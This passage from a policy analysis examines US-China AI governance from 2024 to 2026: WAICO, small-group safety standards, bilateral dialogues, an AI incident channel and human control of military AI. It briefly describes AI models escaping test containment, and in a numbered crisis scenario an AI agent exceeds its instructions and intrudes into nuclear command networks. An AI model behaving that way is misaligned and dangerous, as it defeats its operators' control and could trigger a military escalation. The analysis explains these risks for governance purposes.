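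A second criticism is that these rules protect governments from scrutiny. In its 2023 initiative, China asked for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". A government that uses facial recognition to identify protesters could quote this against its critics. But China and its supporters are not alone in wanting to avoid outside scrutiny. The United States also appealed to sovereignty when it rejected a panel that only reviews research.

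SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether it will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards. China has considerable advantages as host and as the member with the strongest AI industry. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models may later write its safety rules around them, even without a request from Beijing. Zambia's abstention is a small sign that membership does not guarantee a country's vote, although the draft was Russia's, not China's.

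The argument for wide participation is strongest for rules that will bind everyone or determine who can use AI. It is weaker for urgent checks on the most dangerous models, because only a few countries have companies that can build them. Waiting for 193 countries to agree would leave those companies without common rules.

### Safety standards from a small group

Suppose five countries host all the companies that can train the most capable models. Their governments agree that no company may release such a model until independent testers have checked whether it can escape from a closed network. They also agree to warn each other about accidents.

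China's 2023 wording does not clearly forbid this agreement. It opposes exclusive groups formed "to obstruct other countries from developing AI", so both the membership and the purpose matter. If the five publish their standards and admit any country that accepts them, they have a good answer to that objection. They could still keep the details of a few tests secret, such as those that would show a criminal how to make a virus.

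The answer is weaker if the five refuse to sell chips to countries that do not join. China would call this a technology barrier, and countries with no interest in building dangerous models might lose chips they need for hospitals. Yet without some penalty, a company could avoid the tests by moving to a country outside the agreement. A strict rule against blocs would therefore let small groups write safety standards but remove one of their main ways of enforcing them.

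Nuclear testing provides a precedent. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed among themselves to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, then opened the treaty to all countries. More than a hundred signed. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, which benefited many people, including in countries that had no part in the negotiations. China denounced it as a fraud that protected the existing powers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb the following year. China's objection had some merit, since the treaty was easier to accept for countries that had already done their tests.

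China is now one of the few states with advanced AI capabilities. It accepted a small group at Bletchley, and Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden on nuclear decisions involved only two countries. Both cases suggest that China objects less to small groups than to being left out of them. Nine governments and the European Commission left China out when they founded the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 to work on testing methods. Countries do not have to choose between that network and WAICO, since Kenya belongs to both.

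A group can also fail because the capable states do not join. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They called for mandatory testing before the most advanced systems are released, and raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to Mills, China, the United States and Britain declined to sign.

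The declaration's demand for human control is very close to China's own, and the declaration came from a mixed group of countries at the UN, not a military alliance. China's reasons are unknown, but mandatory tests and international oversight would have required much more of China than WAICO does.

Another approach is to limit the subjects governments cooperate on instead of limiting who takes part. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), based on 714 policy documents from four international organisations, recommends cooperation in specific fields before governments try to agree on broad principles. One such project would be a common form for reporting AI accidents, which WAICO and the safety institutes could both use without any government first having to accept China's definition of a bloc or America's definition of a security risk.

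## Talks with the United States on AI risk

Most companies building the most advanced AI are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two countries could address much of the risk without waiting for other countries. Their governments held talks on AI risk in 2024, let them lapse in 2025 and resumed them in 2026. They have agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and have announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. None of this is legally binding, and no inspector checks whether either side complies.

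### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 Xi and President Biden agreed to start official talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The results were modest, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The two governments issued no joint statement and planned no joint project, though both wanted to keep talking.

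The two governments also sent different kinds of officials. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, while the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one, with support from China's technology and planning agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* interprets this as a sign that China treated AI as one more subject that could steady the whole relationship, as climate change once had, whereas the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

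Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues instead that both sides staffed the talks with generalists, and that neither team had the skills to test advanced models or the authority to regulate them.

At the meeting, the Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against limits on chip sales.

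After Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement rules out letting AI launch nuclear missiles on its own, but does not rule out using AI to advise the person who decides. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the statement an important point of agreement, even though both countries show signs of building AI more deeply into their nuclear systems, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

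### The restart in 2026

The talks ended when President Trump took office in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged the incoming team to continue them and found little interest. It attributes their revival to alarm among officials in both capitals in the spring of 2026 over Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. Before Trump flew to Beijing that May, American officials were exploring an emergency channel for AI.

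China announced the result first, on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed the subject in television interviews, which Geopolitechs reproduces. Trump wanted "some guardrails" but thought them hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent wanted something narrower, a protocol to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals.

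Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that China and the United States signed nothing on AI in May. That summer, Asia Society analysts wrote that the Lima statement was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first AI dialogue under Trump took place in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Reuters had named Bessent as the American lead. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected that the meeting would solve no major problem but might produce agreement on basic terms, such as which models count as "frontier", or among the most advanced.

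Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese officials had also questioned whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint. They had reason to ask, because American reviews of new models are voluntary. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies may give the government up to 30 days to test a model in secret before its release, mainly for hacking ability, according to Asia Society.

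Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump was resisting new curbs on the technology at the time, according to the headline of *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

Each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh. The American text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the Chinese one, is nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which China put "in November" and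 the White House "by November".

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's AI agent broke out of a test and entered the computers of a hospital in Shanghai, China would want to know within hours. If the company stopped the agent before it left the company's own network, China would still benefit from a warning, because Chinese laboratories might be running similar tests. But the company would be reluctant to describe the failure to a foreign government, and American officials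 might worry about revealing what the model could do. The two governments have to settle such cases in advance if they want anyone to use the channel.

They also agreed that their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability less dependent on two leaders. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

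### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and had discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails were. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as far apart on wider rules.

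The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

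China's account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted this view. It also does not mention military decisions, guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel from September.

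| Understanding | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Lists from both governments, September | Written, in nearly the same words |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, November | Spoken |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent on television, November | Spoken |
| AI "always" under human control | Xinhua's account, November | Written, as Xi's own position |

The broadcaster VOA reported that the military understanding Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks. This does not necessarily mean China rejected it, because human control of weapons has been Chinese policy since 2021. But without a text, the two governments could disagree about what was said. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

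Bessent's wording is also open to interpretation. An officer who hurriedly approves a program's whole target list is still "involved". The word "major" might exclude a single drone strike or a cyberattack that turns off one power station. The Lima statement covers far fewer decisions but is much clearer, because there is little doubt about what counts as using a nuclear weapon.

### Chinese warnings and the refusal to slow down

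Senior Chinese officials were discussing AI's dangers in unusually strong terms that autumn. In a September essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Rao also mentions threats to economic and social stability. AsiaOne reported that Chen also wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

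In line with Xi's doctrine of holistic national security, China counts threats to the regime among the risks of AI, which limits what it can discuss with the United States. Both governments would want to be warned if an AI agent were out of control in a power grid. But if an American chatbot told Chinese users how to organise a protest, Chinese officials might consider it a security incident, while US officials might consider it free speech.

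In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about such a danger in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

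The essay also provides some evidence in the long-running argument over *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security. It describes the same harm that worries many Western researchers, so the shared concern here does not depend on translating *anquan* as "safety". However, an essay in a party journal can prepare officials for a policy without committing the government to one.

The warnings did not lead China to support a slowdown. On the weekend of Chen Yixin's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. He also wanted the United States to hold back Chinese progress and keep its limits on chip sales, but accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report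 carried by ABC News. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

Some invented numbers illustrate China's objection. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead. If they stop for six months while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to six months. If chip controls halve the speed of Chinese progress during the stop, the lead shrinks only to nine months. If both sides stop completely, it stays at twelve. The second and third arrangements leave China clearly behind, and it would be very hard to persuade American policymakers to accept the first.

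Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, argued in an interview with Chen Qingrui (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that AI governance should not become a tool "to lock in existing technological advantages". He also thought American fear of China was pushing safety aside in Washington. That is a fair criticism of Trump's reasons for rejecting regulation, but it does not address Amodei's concern that the technology is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe.

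### Minutes to decide

Unofficial talks produced more detailed proposals than the governments did. Since 2019, Brookings and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations in September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit. According to AsiaOne, their main fear is that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, and that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it.

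Such a crisis could develop as follows:

1. An American AI agent is tracing hackers who attacked the Pentagon. It exceeds its instructions and enters a network that carries orders to China's nuclear forces.
2. China's defensive software detects the intruder, cuts the connection and automatically attacks the server it came from.
3. American officers do not yet know what their agent has done. They see a Chinese attack on a military server.
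4. Chinese commanders have to choose between three explanations. The agent may have malfunctioned, a third country may have taken it over, or the United States may be trying to disable China's nuclear forces before a strike. If they wait and the last explanation is true, they may lose the ability to respond.

Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, as well as protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words for different levels of automation. In the 2016 talks on autonomous weapons, China had rejected that phrase as too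 vague, an objection that a shared definition would meet.

Red lines would make such incidents rarer but could make each one more frightening. Suppose that without them there would be ten intrusions of this kind, nine accidental and one ordered. If the rules prevented eight of the accidents, one accidental and one ordered intrusion would remain. The world would be safer overall, but the chance that any given intrusion was an attack would rise from 10% to 50%. A country that trusted the rules would therefore have more reason to suspect that an intrusion was ordered.

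This is a good reason to combine red lines with Jiang's other proposal, a military hotline for AI incidents. In the example, an American officer could tell China that the agent had acted without permission and that its operators had shut it down. But a real attacker would say the same. China would have more reason to believe the message if the intrusion stopped at once, American forces stayed where they were, and the caller supplied technical details that let Chinese engineers find every trace of the agent. Those details could reveal how other American agents work, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what to share.

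Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would use a hotline quickly. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

Her objection is strongest when a Chinese AI agent causes the crisis, because a Chinese officer then has to send the first message, perhaps before superiors have decided what to admit. China only has to receive and read the American message if an American agent is the cause. A short standard form could help, provided that leaders authorise duty officers in advance to use it to report that an operation is "unauthorised" or "under investigation".

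Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' plan. The channel announced two weeks after the plan was published resembles Jiang's hotline. But American officials had been exploring a similar idea since May, so the experts may have refined the idea or just anticipated it. The two governments have not said whether soldiers or civilians will operate the channel. Jiang's version would need soldiers, because a finance official could not say whether a military agent had followed its orders.

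### The initiative's vocabulary in Chinese accounts

If the GSI guided these talks, its ideas should appear in the Chinese accounts of them. The published September results and the Shenzhen account do not mention the initiative, indivisible security or opposition to blocs. Their main phrase, "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", includes a term from nuclear arms control.

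In September the presidents added that this relationship should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", a phrase that also appears in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). "Respect" is close to the GSI's second commitment, on sovereignty and each country's choice of political system. During the visit Xi spoke of the two countries' different social systems and development paths, in line with the GSI's position. But "fairness and reciprocity" sounds at least as American. The White House titled its summary *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Trump has long used both words to demand better terms of trade.

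Another GSI theme, the link between development and security, is easier to find. Guo said in May that the two countries should promote both "the development and governance" of AI. But in its 2021 paper on military AI, China had already defended technological progress while asking for restraint, so the pairing is older than the initiative.

China was more willing to use the GSI's language about other people's proposals than in its talks with Trump. Guo's complaint about "confrontation" and the *Global Times* remark about a "Cold War playbook" resemble the GSI's third commitment, but both were criticizing an American executive's essay. Such language would have been awkward in the talks because China was trying to present its relationship with the United States as stable and cooperative.

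The clearest institutional link between the GSI and the talks is the Xiangshan Forum, which its organisers call a platform for the initiative. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told the forum in September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. His speech shows that the forum can be used to argue for talks, but the governments had already agreed to hold them in May.

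### Chips, Taiwan, inspections and a pause

China has discussed AI risk with the United States despite American limits on its access to chips. The initiative's opposition to unilateral sanctions, and its claim that security cannot be separated from development, suggest that China would refuse such talks while the limits were in place. China protested against the limits in Geneva but attended the meeting. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive boarded Trump's plane at a stop in Alaska, which Fudan University reports was widely discussed as a sign about chip sales. Four months later the licensed chips were still not reaching China, according to Stan, but Xi still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened its limits again just before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead.

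China therefore raises chip export controls as a grievance during the talks but has not made its participation depend on them. This could change once the talks turn to something the United States wants badly. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to export controls among the questions the governments still have to settle.

Taiwan is a harder test, because China considers the island a matter of sovereignty, the "basic premise" of the GSI. In July 2024, China's foreign ministry suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Xi still agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear decisions. The American television station WPLG reported in *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with China's Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026) that Xi sought a halt to the arms sales at the September 2026 summit. China's list of eight results does not mention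 Taiwan, so Xi accepted the AI channel without a published concession on the subject.

In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Xinhua's account places the warning immediately after Xi's remarks on AI. Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. The presidents may have privately traded concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, but the published accounts show no sign of it. A sharp dispute over Taiwan could still end the AI talks, and is also the most likely setting for the crisis that Sisson and Jiang fear.

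The initiative's concept paper has no system for checking promises, and neither do the AI agreements. This match is only weak evidence that the initiative is useful for predicting such agreements, because Washington did not publicly ask for such a system. American companies would resist Chinese inspectors at least as strongly as Chinese companies would resist American ones.

China's refusal to pause AI development also fits the initiative. If security and development are inseparable, a pause that keeps China behind harms its security, and few Chinese officials would call the American fear behind the proposal a "legitimate" concern. But Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Since the two governments hold opposite views of alliances and sanctions, those views probably don't explain why both refused.

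China calls for broad participation in setting AI rules, but it discusses the most dangerous AI accidents with only the United States. That choice fits the Global Security Initiative less well than China's refusal of a pause does. China abstained on the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, so its firmest promise on that subject is the one it made to the United States alone.

### Strength, accidents and a calm relationship

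The GSI has existed since 2022, so it cannot explain why the talks began in 2024, stopped in 2025 and resumed in 2026. The change of government in the United States explains the interruption, and alarm over Mythos is the best explanation for the resumption.

Fear of accidents also explains several Chinese choices. An incident channel is useful mainly to governments that expect something to go wrong. The summer's safety-test incidents, which the German Marshall Fund lists, involved the Chinese model Kimi K3 as well as American models, so China had reason to worry about its own laboratories. But agreeing to a channel requires very little of a government, so it is weak evidence of deep fear.

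Relative strength better explains what China refused. A country that is behind wants rules for the leader's most powerful models but does not want to make the gap permanent. The United States, which Trump says is ahead "by a lot", prefers to keep advancing. But relative strength does not easily explain China's hostile reply to Amodei. If China mainly wanted to slow its rival, it could have praised the call for American restraint and rejected only the part about chips.

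A third motive, the wish for calm relations, may explain why disputes over chips and Taiwan did not block the talks. Bessent handled AI alongside tariffs, and the trade truce was due to expire in January 2027. Xi had much to lose if a dispute over AI disrupted the other negotiations, and a modest agreement made the summits look productive. This fits Geopolitechs' account that in 2024 China already treated the AI talks as part of a broader effort to stabilize relations.

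Asia Society's analysts add that in both countries, the people who can test advanced models are not the people with power, so a promise by two presidents may lead to meetings but little else. They expect one to two years of work on narrow subjects first, such as hacking and biological misuse. They suggest nuclear, biological and radiological dangers as a promising start, because neither country wants others to gain the relevant abilities, and American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for such risks since 2024.

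Use of the incident channel could eventually help show which of these motives is stronger in each government. If a Chinese or American model caused an accident that the other country had not noticed, a government that mostly feared accidents would report it, while one that mostly wanted to look strong or keep a summit pleasant would be tempted to stay silent.
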